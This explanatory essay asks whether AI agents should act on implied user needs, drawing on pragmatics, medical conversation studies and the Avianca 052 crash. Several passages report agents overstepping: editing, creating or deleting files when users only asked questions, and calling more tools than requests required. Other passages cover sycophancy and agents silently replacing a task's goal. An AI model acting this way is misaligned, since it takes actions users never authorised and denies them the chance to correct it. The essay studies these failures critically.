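# Should AI agents change a task's goal because of what a user implies?

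## What an implicit cue is and what an agent can do about it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task for a user, often with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a company database. The user describes what they want in ordinary language, and the agent decides which steps to take and which tools to use. The work can last minutes or hours, and during that time users complain, say thanks, pass on news or answer questions with one word. Few of these remarks are instructions, but some are relevant to what the user now needs, and the agent has to decide whether to act on them.

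Suppose an agent is writing a full quarterly report, forty pages with tables for every division. Halfway through, the user writes, "ok, the board call moved to 3". The user may want a short summary instead, since few people would read forty pages just before a call. They may want the agent to hurry. Or they may simply be passing on a fact, perhaps because the agent also keeps their calendar. The user hasn't said whether the call has anything to do with the report, or whether it was moved earlier or later, so there may even be more time than before.

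The task goal is the result the agent is working towards, here the full report, as distinct from the tone or format of its replies. An implicit cue is anything in a user's message that suggests a changed need without stating it. The board-call remark may be one. A curt reply or a sudden run of typing mistakes can also be a cue, even if the user doesn't mean anything by it. Cues like these are possible signs of affect, which is a person's emotion or mood. An affect inference is an agent's judgement of a user's affect from their behaviour, mostly their text. Such inferences are easy to get wrong, because someone who types "fine." may be angry or busy, or may always reply that way.

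### How a remark can mean more than its words

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) explained how people hint. People in a conversation normally assume that the others are cooperating, that is, contributing what the conversation's purpose requires at that point. Sometimes a remark would fail that standard unless the speaker also had some further thought in mind. If the speaker expects the hearer to be able to work this out, the speaker has suggested the further thought without saying it, which Grice called an implicature.

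In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Alan concludes that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so, because otherwise her reply wouldn't answer his question. If he had asked what she was doing today, he would have learned from the same reply only that she was going to work. Barb could also have added, without contradicting herself, that she might be able to leave early, and then her answer would no longer have implied that she wasn't going.

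Grice listed what a hearer uses to work out what a speaker implies: the ordinary meaning of the words, the assumption of cooperation, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know that they do. An agent often lacks some of that shared knowledge. The user's news about the board call has an obvious point if both of them know that the report is for the board, but not if the agent has never heard of the board. The user may not know how long the report will take, or that a shorter one would save time. Grice also allowed that what a speaker implies can be an open list of possible explanations, with none singled out. The board-call remark fits that description fairly well, since it could mean "wrap it up", "make it shorter" or "send me what you have", and the user may not have chosen between them.

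This is why a hint gives an agent weaker authority than an instruction. If a user writes "make it one page instead" and one page turns out to be wrong, the mistake is theirs. A user who only mentions the call can still add "no rush, keep going" without contradicting themselves, and if the agent delivers one page, they can fairly complain that they never asked for it. The agent chose that reading from several, so it is more responsible for the result.

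But people do hold one another to what they meant, which limits the argument. In *Commitment and communication*, Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge stories about broken promises. In one story, Jack tells Ben that he needs his €200 back by Monday to pay the rent. Ben promises to pay him back but doesn't name a day, and he pays on Thursday. Readers were about as inclined to think Ben owed an apology as readers of a version in which he had promised the money "before Monday". This comparison is weak evidence (121 people read some version of the story, and the difference was not significant, at p = 0.09), but over three studies Bonalumi and colleagues concluded that explicitness mattered less than whether the hearer was relying on the promise and both sides knew it.

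The result does not carry over directly, because a promise binds the speaker, while the question here is what a remark permits the hearer to do. It does suggest that shared knowledge strengthens a hint. A user who said at the start that the report was for the board could hardly object if the agent treated 3 o'clock as a deadline, though they could still object to getting a different document.

### What a cue might change

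A cue may call only for a change in how the agent replies, such as shorter messages, fewer progress updates or no jokes. It may change a detail or constraint of the task, so that the agent delivers the same report by half past two. Or it may change the task's goal, so that the agent writes a one-page summary instead of the report. The last two are easy to confuse, but only a change in the result the agent works towards is a goal revision, whether the agent makes it silently or with the user's agreement.

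The line between a detail and a goal is not sharp. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), which tests agents whose users revise their requests mid-conversation, represents a task as a set of small goals, G = {g₁, …, gₙ}. The user can add, delete or replace a goal, and swapping one programming language for another counts as a replacement like any other. This makes scoring simple, but the notation does not weight the goals, so dropping one chart and dropping all the commentary each count as a single deletion. A rough test for telling a detail from a goal is whether the user would still recognise the outcome as what they ordered. A user who ordered a full report would recognise it if it arrived early, but would not recognise a one-page summary as that report, however good it was.

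Sometimes a changed detail forces a changed goal. If a report needs four more hours of work and the call it is for is now two hours away, the agent can't finish the report as planned. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools while talking with a user, includes cases where the agent finds it can't complete part of a task as the user specified it. A good agent then reports the problem and either asks for a revised goal or offers alternatives, rather than failing quietly or choosing arbitrarily. For someone returning a shirt, the alternatives could include a different size or a refund.

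### The agent's five options

After the board-call remark, the agent can do one of the following:

- carry on with the full report;
- adjust its manner, keeping the report as it is but cutting its own messages to a line;
- ask a clarifying question, meaning one that it puts to the user before acting, such as "Do you need the report for that call?";
- propose a change: "I can have a one-page summary ready by 2:30 and finish the full report afterwards. Shall I?";
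- change the goal silently, and deliver one page.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a test of how agents cope with miscommunication and shifting wishes, gives the agent fewer options. At each turn, the agent may continue acting, ask the user, or submit a proposal. Silently changing the goal is not a separate option, and someone watching the agent's moves could mistake it for continuing the task. This is dangerous because the user learns of the change only when the document arrives at five to three, too late to object.

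Two older strands of research on artificial agents, both discussed in *Proactive AI* (2026), give some support to carrying on with the original goal. Bratman and colleagues treated plans as partial commitments, which spare an agent from deciding everything afresh at every moment. Cohen and Levesque formalised when a change of belief permits an agent to drop a goal. On this view, the agent should reconsider the report only if the user's remark changes what it believes about what the user wants or what it can still achieve.

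Asking a question interrupts the user and makes the agent wait. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask useful questions, compares asking with proceeding from the same conversation so far, h, which only partly reveals the user's goal, G. Each completed episode τ has a utility U(τ, G), which includes any penalty for bothering the user. Asking is worthwhile when the episodes that follow it have a higher expected utility than those that follow proceeding. A question therefore has no value if its answer would not change the agent's next steps. For example, the answer to "Is it an important call?" would not change them, but asking "Is the report for the call?" could save an afternoon's work.

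Proposing a change often takes less of the user's effort than asking, since the user can answer with one word, but the agent needs a decent guess first. It may be able to improve its guess without the user's help. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, counts a hidden intent as recoverable if the agent can infer or elicit it from the available evidence, including earlier sessions, workspace files and a targeted question. For example, the calendar entry for the board call may list the quarterly report as its first item, and the agent can learn a good deal from that without disturbing anyone.

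### Over-reading, under-reading and sycophancy

Current agents both over-read, which means acting on a need or feeling that the user does not have, and under-read, which means failing to act on a need that the user has signalled indirectly.

An agent can over-read a user by treating a question as an order. Lim and Neo (2026) tested this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real sessions of people working with a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had a language model take the user's place for up to three exchanges. A model or script in that role is called a simulated user. In one version of the test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 still edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the user asked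 DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible something was, the model built it and reported that it was fully feasible.

In another session Kimi K3 reasoned, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and edited the file. This inference is sensible and close to the reasoning Grice described, since programmers who ask why something is slow often do want it faster. Linguists call a question that invites a solution an indirect speech act, an utterance that does one thing by way of another. The model's mistake was to treat a possible request as permission. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, classifies this error as "intent misinterpretation", in which the agent takes a feasibility question, a comparison or a conditional statement as authorisation to act.

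The counts overstate how often agents made uninvited changes to working code, because Lim and Neo counted any edit as a failure. A human checker agreed with their automated judge on 7 of 10 sampled cases, and in the other three the agent had edited only comments or documentation. With the sample weighted to represent all 300 runs, the checker upheld about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. Ten cases are very few, but the rate of uninvited changes to working code could be little more than half the reported figures.

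*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested for under-reading with 205 simulated scenarios built around requirements that users expect an agent to meet but never state. A user at a medical appointment, for example, wants the phone on Do Not Disturb but still wants emergency contacts to get through. GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure doesn't show how often today's agents miss implied requirements in ordinary use, because the paper kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and stronger models have appeared since February 2026. The missing information was also mostly in the agent's surroundings, such as the state of a device or a calendar, rather than in the user's own words, as it is with the board-call remark.

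Efforts to avoid one of these errors tend to invite the other. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, put the trade-off into a formula. They studied agents with access to private data, where a user asks to check a bank balance and the agent fetches the transaction history as well. Let θ be the probability that the request really requires a given step, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a step that it requires, and c⁺ the cost of taking one that it does not. Taking the step has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, and leaving it out has an expected cost of θc⁻. The agent should therefore take the step when

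θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If an omission is nine times as bad as an excess, a chance of just over 10% that an action is needed is enough to justify taking it. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a way to organise their results and don't claim that models make this calculation. The results fit a low threshold. All seven models they tested called more tools than the literal request required, between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many on average. Precise requests produced almost no excess, while vague ones led the models to call about 2.7 times the necessary number.

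The same arithmetic applies to the board call, which is why the five options need such different amounts of evidence. Shorter replies do almost no harm if the guess is wrong, so a faint hint is enough to justify them. Silently replacing the report could leave the user without it. If that would be nine times as bad as missing the hint, the agent should be at least 90% sure before replacing the report, and seven words about a meeting time will rarely make it that sure.

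Sycophancy means favouring a user's approval or stated view over accuracy or the user's real interests. It differs from over-reading because a sycophantic agent may understand the user correctly. Suppose the user sounds tense about the call, and the agent leaves the fall in revenue out of the summary to spare them. Even if the agent is right about the user's mood, the user will go into the call unprepared.

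*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls a response sycophantic when the user gives a cue, the response moves towards it, and the move comes at the expense of independent judgment or proper correction. The cue can be an implied belief or preference as well as a stated one. Politeness and warmth do not qualify by themselves. Other researchers use "sycophancy" more broadly. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between "substantive" sycophancy, in which a model's judgment shifts with the user's signals, and "social" sycophancy, such as excessive praise, which may leave the judgment unchanged.

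An agent that follows its instructions exactly can still be called sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a 2021 description by Cotra, in which sycophants include people who only want to "satisfy the letter of your instructions regardless of long-term consequences". An agent that delivers its report during the call, because the user asked for forty pages, would come close to fitting that description.

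### Three positions

There are roughly three views on what an agent should do with an implicit cue. The first, "infer and act", is that the agent should work out what the user needs and deliver it, which is the ideal behind Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios. The second, "infer and ask", is that the agent should guess what the user needs but check with them before changing the goal, if the check is worth the interruption, as in *CLEAT*. The third is that the agent should keep to the stated task, such as the full report, until the user explicitly replaces it. The closest match in recent research is the standard that Zhang and colleagues use, which counts only what the user's words literally entail. They distinguish this from what a particular user would want and from what a company's policy permits, and they do not claim that the three coincide.

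## Patients and doctors: how people raise a need without stating it

Whether an agent should act on a hint, check it or ignore it depends partly on what people do when they need something they haven't asked for. People don't reliably tell one another when their needs change, so an agent can't safely assume that users will. For about fifty years, researchers have studied recordings of real conversations to find out what people do instead. Many of the recordings are of medical consultations, which resemble the quarterly report example. The doctor is working on a task, usually diagnosing one complaint, while the patient knows less about the work and may feel awkward about redirecting it.

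### How conversation analysts work

Conversation analysis uses audio or video recordings to study how people reach an understanding turn by turn. The sociologist Harvey Sacks developed it with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Analysts transcribe each recording in detail, including silences to a tenth of a second, overlapping speech, changes of pitch and often where people are looking. They collect many instances of one practice, such as turning down an invitation, and look for what they have in common. Cases that break the pattern are especially useful because people's reactions can reveal what they expected, as when someone takes offence at not being greeted.

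An analyst can't observe what a speaker privately meant, so the main evidence is what the other person does next. Suppose Ann says, "It's freezing in here", and Bill answers, "Sorry, I'll shut the window." Bill has treated her remark as a complaint he should act on. If Ann replies, "No, leave it, I like the air", she shows that he misunderstood her. This method is good at finding the ways people hint at needs, but it is poor at counting needs because recordings don't reveal the ones nobody hints at.

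Barnes and Woods (2024), in *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, reviewed 177 studies of this kind on primary care. The data were in 17 languages, but 121 studies came from the United States or Britain. The findings below may therefore describe British and American consultations better than those elsewhere.

### How people hint, hedge and correct

People usually accept an invitation or agree with an opinion promptly and in few words. When they refuse or disagree, they tend to pause, hedge and give a reason. Analysts call this pattern preference organisation. "Preference" here refers to the form of the reply, not to what the speaker wants, so someone who is glad to miss a party can still decline with a pause and an excuse. If a colleague asks, "Could you check these tables tonight?", a yes may be just "Sure". A no is more likely to come after a short silence, as "Well, I could have a look,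 it's just that I've got the kids." Most colleagues would understand this as a refusal. Similarly, a user who answers an agent's "Does this outline look right?" with "well, I suppose it covers everything" probably isn't happy with the outline.

People also lead up to a request with a preliminary question, such as "Are you busy this afternoon?", and both parties know that something will follow. "No, why?" invites the request, while "I'm on calls until six" lets the asker drop the matter before anyone has refused anything. A preliminary also gives the hearer a chance to offer first. Curl and Drew (2008), in *Contingency and Action*, repeat an example in which a borrower has barely begun to say that they would like to keep a book longer when the owner breaks in to say they are "perfectly welcome". Some analysts conclude from such cases that people would generally rather receive an offer than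 make a request. Curl and Drew think the evidence for this is "at least equivocal", which is a reason not to assume that a user who hasn't asked for something is waiting for the agent to guess it.

People often guess wrong, and they use repair, an orderly set of practices, to handle problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) divides a repair into the trouble source, the signal that something is wrong and the solution. Either party can give the signal or supply the solution, but people generally prefer to let speakers correct themselves. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) reports a survey of twelve languages in which someone began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

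Third-position repair matters most for hints. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes it as a sequence in which one person says something, the other's reply shows how they understood it, and the first can then correct them. If a manager asks, "Can you cut the report?" and hears, "OK, I'll take it out of the pack", the manager can say, "No, I meant make it shorter", before anyone has removed anything. This works only if the hearer shows their understanding before acting on it. An agent that silently changes the goal prevents this repair, but the user can still correct an agent that gives notice, such as "Cutting this to one page for the 3 o'clock call", and then waits a moment.

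### Hesitant wording and serious trouble

Curl and Drew compared requests in phone calls between family and friends with requests in out-of-hours calls to British doctors. Family and friends mostly used forms such as "can you" or "could you", while callers to the doctor more often began with "I wonder if". The obvious explanation is that people are more polite to doctors. Calls from private homes to service organisations seemed to support this, because they also contained "I wonder if".

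After looking at more recordings, however, Curl and Drew concluded that the setting mattered less than what the speaker thought might prevent the request from being granted. Someone who asks "Can you pick me up at six?" speaks as if the hearer can provide the lift. A caller who says "I wonder if someone could come and look at him" leaves open whether a doctor is free and whether the case deserves a visit.

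Curl and Drew found no easily discernible relation between a caller's circumstances and how strongly the caller claimed to need help. Most callers merely wondered whether help was available, and some described what sounded like serious problems without treating them as serious. One patient was 83 and had been unable to keep food or drink down for more than three days. Another was an asthmatic child who still had difficulty breathing after taking medicine. Softening a message in this way is called mitigation, and it can hide an emergency, as it did on Avianca Flight 052. So an agent should be slow to treat "I wonder if you could maybe look at the totals" as a low priority. The user may be quite sure that the totals are wrong but doubt that the agent can check them, or that checking them is its job.

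### Reporting a problem and leaving the solution open

People can also get help without asking for it. For *Recruitment*, Kendrick and Drew (2016) collected about 300 cases from video recordings of friends, relatives and colleagues, and ordered the ways people get help, from most explicit to least.

| What the person did | Example from the recordings | How the other person responded |
|---|---|---|
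| Requested help | Graham, with a cigarette but no light, asked Daniel to pass "those matches" | Daniel tossed them over |
| Reported a problem | Kerry complained of having to eat dinner in front of the researchers' camera | James suggested turning it off for a while and walked towards it |
| Gave an alert | Travis, signing a form on his knee, said "oh god" | Kevin offered him something to lean on |
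| Showed a difficulty without words | Mark tilted his head to look at a picture that was upside down for him | Rachael held the book up |
| Gave no sign of difficulty | Becky got up to answer her phone, with Shannon's chair in her way | Shannon slid the chair forward |

According to Kendrick and Drew, only a request obliges the hearer to help. A report or an alert gives them an opportunity to help but leaves them to work out how. Kerry never asked for the camera to go off, so James might have moved her plate instead or told her not to worry.

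Since the solution is the helper's own idea, the other person may not want it. Travis turned down Kevin's offer with "no. I'll cope." Kevin lost nothing by offering, but it would have been odd for him to take the form away and put something under it without asking. Shannon and Rachael did act without asking, but moving a chair a few inches and lifting a book are easy to undo. Five cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier argument about how much harm a mistake can do.

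Kendrick and Drew also distinguish two uses of "I need". A speaker who says "I need that pen back actually" is telling the hearer what to do, while one who says "I need to plan my Shakespeare lesson" is describing a problem and leaving the hearer to work out what to do. The board-call remark neither tells the hearer what to do nor describes a problem.

People who get no response to a hint can ask instead. In one recording, Liz rubbed her lip, but her friend Charlotte was looking away, so Liz asked to borrow some more moisturiser. The missed hint delayed her by a few seconds. Asking is harder when a patient is afraid about their health and the doctor has a full waiting room.

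### Clues in the consulting room

In *A model of empathic communication in the medical interview* (1997), Suchman and colleagues studied 11 transcripts and 12 videotapes of visits to 21 primary care physicians. Patients seldom named an emotion unprompted, usually offering a clue instead. If the physician invited them to say more, they might then state the worry directly. But in most of the interviews, the physician let both clues and open statements of feeling pass, usually returning to questions about symptoms. Some patients then tried again, sometimes repeatedly and with growing intensity. Suchman and colleagues agreed on what counted as a clue by discussing each case, so the study describes a pattern but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

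*Clues to Patients' Explanations and Concerns About Their Illnesses* (Lang, Floyd and Beine, 2000) lists clues that patients give: expressions of worry, attempts to explain a symptom, wording that stresses a particular concern, behaviour that suggests an unmet expectation, and stories that link the patient with an illness. A patient with a cough tells such a story by mentioning, without asking a question, that a brother's lung cancer began the same way.

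A doctor can notice a plain clue, guess its cause correctly, and still not find out what the patient wants. *Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long‐COVID* (2024) analyses a consultation in which the doctor opens with "Everything's good?" and the patient answers "I wish". The doctor asks why, learns only that she is "not comfortable", and guesses that she has had Covid. She confirms it and adds that it was serious, but she doesn't ask for help. He never finds out what she wants from him, and her concern remains unmet.

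In *A study of patient clues and physician responses*, Levinson, Gorawara-Bhat and Lamb (2000) counted clues in a larger sample of 116 randomly chosen routine visits to 54 primary care physicians and 62 surgeons, audiotaped in Oregon and Colorado in 1994. A clue was a direct or indirect comment about the patient's personal life or emotions. At least one occurred in 52% of the primary care visits and 53% of the surgical ones. Visits with clues averaged 2.6 clues in primary care and 1.9 in surgery. Patients brought up about 70% of the clues themselves, and physicians prompted the rest.

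Most of the clues that patients volunteered were emotional (76% in primary care and 60% in surgery). In surgery, 70% of the emotional clues concerned the medical condition, while in primary care 80% concerned psychological or social troubles. Surgeons responded positively to patients' emotions in 38% of cases and primary care physicians in 21%. A positive response could be modest. In an example from the University of Chicago Medical Center's *Physicians often miss patient communication clues* (2000), a patient who used to walk seven or eight miles a day says "it gets real frustrating". The physician admits to being frustrated too, and says that the patient must feel it far more.

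Visits in which the physician missed a clue averaged 20.1 minutes, compared with 17.6 for visits with a positive response. A plausible reason is that patients whose clue got no response raised the issue again, usually more than once. Saving that time would be useful to busy doctors and to designers of agents, but the difference in averages is not enough to show that listening shortens visits.

But this is a correlation, because Levinson and colleagues observed ordinary visits and did not assign physicians to respond to clues or ignore them. A patient with complicated troubles may need a long visit whatever the physician does, and may also give more clues, so the physician has more chances to miss one. Any longer conversation also leaves more time for clues to be given and missed. The physicians who responded well may also have been more efficient in general. The figures are evidence against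 the fear that acknowledging a worry must lengthen a visit, but only an experiment could show that it shortens one.

These studies show that people often fail to respond to signals of need, but they provide much less evidence about when a signal justifies doing a different job. The physician who sympathised about the walking did not change the treatment, and most of the missed opportunities called for a change of manner or a question rather than a new goal.

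### When doctors read too much into a hint

Research on antibiotics comes closer to that question, because here patients' hints do affect the treatment. Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, report that in 68 visits by adults with respiratory infections, only one patient asked outright for antibiotics. Nine lobbied more openly than by hinting, for example by saying that a medicine had worked before. Others mentioned that "We're leaving for vacation on Monday" or that they had a big case at work. Such facts don't help with the diagnosis, so the physician looks for another reason the patient mentioned them, and usually concludes that the patient wants a quick fix. This is the kind of inference Grice described, and the Monday vacation is much like the board call at three.

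Physicians also read expectations into the way patients describe their illness. They are more likely to think that a patient expects an antibiotic after "I'm worried it's strep throat" than after "I have a sore throat". When a patient or parent names a bacterial infection like this, physicians are more likely to feel under pressure and to prescribe. Parents sometimes nudge the diagnosis too. Asked whether a boy was coughing a lot, one parent said, "Not a lot but it sounds deep." Studies of respiratory infections have linked such nudging with inappropriate prescriptions.

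Some of these physicians may be reading too much into what parents say. A parent who mentions strep throat may want antibiotics, or may want to hear that it isn't strep. Other physicians probably read the wish correctly and gave in to it, although antibiotics do nothing for a viral cold. That mistake is closer to sycophancy. A physician could take the worry seriously, explain the diagnosis and prescribe nothing.

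### "Something else" and "anything else"

Physicians can avoid much of this guesswork by asking, and a well-known experiment tested how they should phrase the question. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, recruited 20 family physicians in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients with acute conditions. Before the visit, each patient listed their concerns in a survey. Each physician first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then assigned the physicians at random to one of two questions, which they were to ask once the patient had presented the main complaint:

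- "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?"
- "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?"

Each physician watched a short training video and then saw about seven more patients. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary by the US health agency that funded the trial, reports that among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% of those who heard "something" said yes, against 53% of those who heard "anything". Heritage attributes the difference to the use of "any" in negative sentences. English speakers say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain", so a question with "any" slightly favours the answer no. Textbooks on medical interviewing had been recommending the "anything" version.

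In the ordinary visits, 37% of patients with more than one concern left with a non-trivial one unmet, meaning that they had listed it beforehand but the visit did not cover it. The "something" question multiplied the odds of an unmet concern by 0.154, which lowers the probability to about 8%, the 78% reduction that Heritage and colleagues report. The difference between asking the "anything" question and asking no question was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). Neither question changed the length of the visit or led patients to raise more concerns that they had not listed. The "something" question therefore seems to have helped patients raise concerns they already had, without suggesting new ones.

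The wording of a question can change what people disclose, even when the information requested is the same. An agent that ends a draft by asking "Anything else?" makes it easy for the user to say no, so it shouldn't treat that no as strong evidence that the user is satisfied. Agents should be just as cautious about answers to the clarifying questions they ask in the middle of a task.

It is less certain how much the choice between "some" and "any" matters. In the earlier study, only about ten physicians asked each question. *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, by Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, including Heritage, reports a similar comparison in England with 21 doctors and 320 patients. It found no sign that "some" brought out more concerns than "any", but there was little room for improvement. Of 252 patients with complete answers, only nine reported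 leaving with a planned concern unspoken, three of them in the group whose doctors asked neither question. In recordings without either question, about half the patients raised further issues unprompted. The English doctors also worded the question slightly differently, asking "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", and saw patients with long-standing as well as new problems.

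Leydon and colleagues suggest that the timing of the question may matter more than its wording. In their recordings, doctors who asked about other concerns tended to do so late in the consultation. Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999) found that a new concern came up late in the visit 34.9% of the time when the physician had not asked for the patient's concerns, and 14.9% of the time when the physician had. That comparison is observational, but it makes sense that a worry is easier to deal with before most of the visit has gone to something else. Asking early may lengthen the visit. Consultations in Leydon's "some" group averaged 11.6 minutes and the others 10.2. Leydon and colleagues did not consider the difference meaningful, though over thirty patients it would add up to 42 minutes.

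Even a good question may exclude some answers without the asker noticing. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, examined 144 videotaped visits and found that the wording of a doctor's question about additional concerns could discourage patients from mentioning problems a doctor had already diagnosed. A patient with a sore throat and long-standing diabetes may say there is nothing else, because the diabetes isn't new. Similarly, if an agent asks a user about "any changes to the report," the user may not mention that the report is no longer needed.

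### What changes when people type

Some of these devices also work in writing. A user can type "well", "I wonder if" or "the formatting keeps breaking", and the agent can respond as a listener would. But writing lacks much of the evidence that conversation analysts rely on. In speech, a silence of nearly a second before "fine" often signals reluctance, but in a chat window, a ten-minute gap may mean that the user was reluctant or just away from the keyboard. Text also lacks intonation, so a cheerful "great" looks the same as a weary one. The agent can't see a furrowed brow, and people are less likely to type "oh god" than to mutter it.

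Intonation also helps people recognise that a repair has begun. In an example from *Mm, Wat?* (2025), a speaker mentions a disc without making clear which one, the listener offers "horizontally", and the speaker confirms it. The listener's reply is a request for confirmation, but typed without a question mark it could be read as an instruction. The paper's detector for such requests combines wording with prosody (features such as pitch and rhythm) to improve on systems that use text or sound alone.

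A voice agent receives the sound of a person's speech, which text leaves out, but it may still not understand what the person means. *Everything Counts* (2025) applies conversation analysis to people talking with voice agents, where anything a person says may count as a turn that calls for a reply. It cites users' complaints that such an agent keeps interrupting them. The agent may answer when a person pauses to think or mutters to a friend. With other people, someone can mutter a remark to draw attention to a difficulty without demanding anything, but this is hard to do with a listener that responds to everything.

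Repair is also less dependable with a chatbot than with a person. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* used repair to expose unreliable behaviour in language models over several turns. As its title suggests, a model may reject a user's correction or, at the other extreme, abandon a sound answer merely because the user questioned it. Either fault makes it riskier for an agent to act on a guess and rely on the user to correct it later.

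As a partial remedy, *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* advises doctors who work remotely to ask for all of a patient's concerns at the start, because these doctors miss some nonverbal signs of emotion and patients often don't mention their main concern first. This is professional advice not backed by a trial, but it fits what Marvel and colleagues saw during in-person visits.

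People also find some things easier to write than to say while someone is looking at them. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes a written form that patients completed before seeing their doctor. Its specific questions helped them raise low mood and other subjects they found hard to voice. One woman with lupus feared that the pain in her side came from her liver, but was reluctant to say so in case she seemed to be telling the doctor what to look for. Patients like her found such worries easier to raise because the form had explicit questions about them, which a blank message box lacks.

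## Avianca Flight 052: a need that was hinted at and missed

Patients have no standard way to tell a doctor that a worry is urgent, but pilots have set phrases for reporting a fuel shortage and declaring an emergency. Avianca Flight 052, a Colombian airliner, ran out of fuel near New York on 25 January 1990 after its crew had mentioned the shortage on the radio several times without using those phrases. Recorders captured what the crew said to one another as well as to the controllers, so investigators could compare what the crew meant with what the controllers understood, which is rarely possible with a recording of a medical visit.

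### The radio exchange

Avianca Flight 052, a Boeing 707, was flying from Bogotá to John F. Kennedy Airport (JFK) by way of Medellín. Bad weather had slowed traffic, and controllers made the plane circle in three places for a total of 1 hour and 17 minutes. The radio messages below come from *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent to the aviation regulator four weeks after the crash. The cockpit conversation, which was in Spanish, comes from the NTSB's final report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

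At 8:44 pm a controller told the crew to expect to circle until 9:05. The first officer, who made all the plane's radio calls, answered, "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long they could hold and which alternate airport they had planned for. The first officer said that they could hold for "about five minutes" and that the alternate had been Boston, "but we can't do it now", because they would run out of fuel. A second controller, who was assisting the first, had just begun a phone call to find the plane a place in the queue and missed the remark about Boston. He told the next control facility only that the plane could hold for five more minutes. In less than a minute the crew had clearance to head for JFK.

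For the next half-hour, controllers gave the flight routine service, including having it fly a full circle to space it from other planes. But at 9:09 the flight engineer said the controllers "already know that we are in bad condition", and the crew took an instruction to descend as a sign that they were getting priority.

At 9:23 the captain could not see the runway and abandoned the landing. He told the first officer, "tell them we are in emergency." The first officer radioed that they would try again and added, "we're running out of fuel". The tower controller answered, "Okay." The captain repeated his order and asked whether the first officer had passed it on. "Yes sir, I already advised him," the first officer said. A minute later he ended a routine acknowledgement to the next controller with "we're running out of fuel sir". This controller also said "Okay" and gave him a new heading.

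At 9:26 the same controller proposed taking the plane about fifteen miles northeast before turning it back towards the runway, and asked whether that was "fine with you and your fuel". The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much." Four minutes later the controller told him to climb, but he declined and mentioned the fuel again. At 9:32 he radioed, "we just lost two engines and we need priority please". At 9:34 the controller asked whether they had enough fuel to reach the airport, and got no answer. The plane had crashed into a hillside at Cove Neck, Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard.

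### What the controllers thought they had heard

The first controller told NTSB investigators that he took "priority" to mean the crew wanted to leave the holding pattern and go to JFK. He had arranged that, so Boston no longer seemed relevant and he saw no need to pass the request on. His assistant reasoned similarly. The controller who accepted the plane from them assumed that after five minutes it would have to fly to its alternate, and nobody told him it couldn't.

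The tower controller recalled hearing about a "fuel problem". He believed the crew could make another approach and then divert. He assumed his assistant had passed the remark on, but the assistant had been on the phone and hadn't heard it. The last controller said that nothing had "triggered my sixth sense" and that the pilot's tone was very matter of fact. When the crew reported losing two engines, he thought they meant engine number two.

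The first controllers did notice a request, but they underestimated how much the crew needed. They acted on their modest interpretation within a minute and considered the matter closed. The crew seem to have taken the prompt clearance as a sign that the controllers had understood them.

The tower controller's "Okay" didn't show the first officer that he had been misunderstood, so he couldn't correct the mistake. If the controller had said, "Understood, one more approach and then your alternate", the first officer could have said that this was wrong. Similarly, when an agent answers "Got it" to a remark about a deadline, the user can't tell how the agent has understood the remark.

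### How a listener gets from a statement to a request

The philosopher John Searle explained how a sentence phrased as a statement can serve as a request. Goguen, Linde and Murphy applied his account to cockpit talk in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (1986). In one of their examples, the captain of a United Airlines jet that crashed at Portland in 1978 says, "What I need is the wind, really." The sentence literally describes a need, but in context he is telling a colleague to give him the wind information.

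Searle listed conditions that a proper request must meet. A speaker can make the request indirectly by drawing attention to one of them.

| Condition | What it requires | An indirect request that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | The listener is able to do the act | "Can you get the wind?" |
| Propositional content | The speaker refers to a future act of the listener's | "Will you be getting the wind?" |
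| Sincerity | The speaker wants the listener to do it | "What I need is the wind, really" |
| Essential | The utterance counts as an attempt to get the listener to do it | "We can't plan the landing without the wind", which gives a reason for doing it |

The captain's colleague can reach the request like this:

1. The captain has said that he needs the wind.
2. He is busy flying, so he probably isn't describing his state of mind for its own sake. He must have some further purpose.
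3. Wanting a piece of information is a condition of sincerely asking for it.
4. I can get the information, and he has the authority to ask me for it.
5. He is therefore probably asking me for it.

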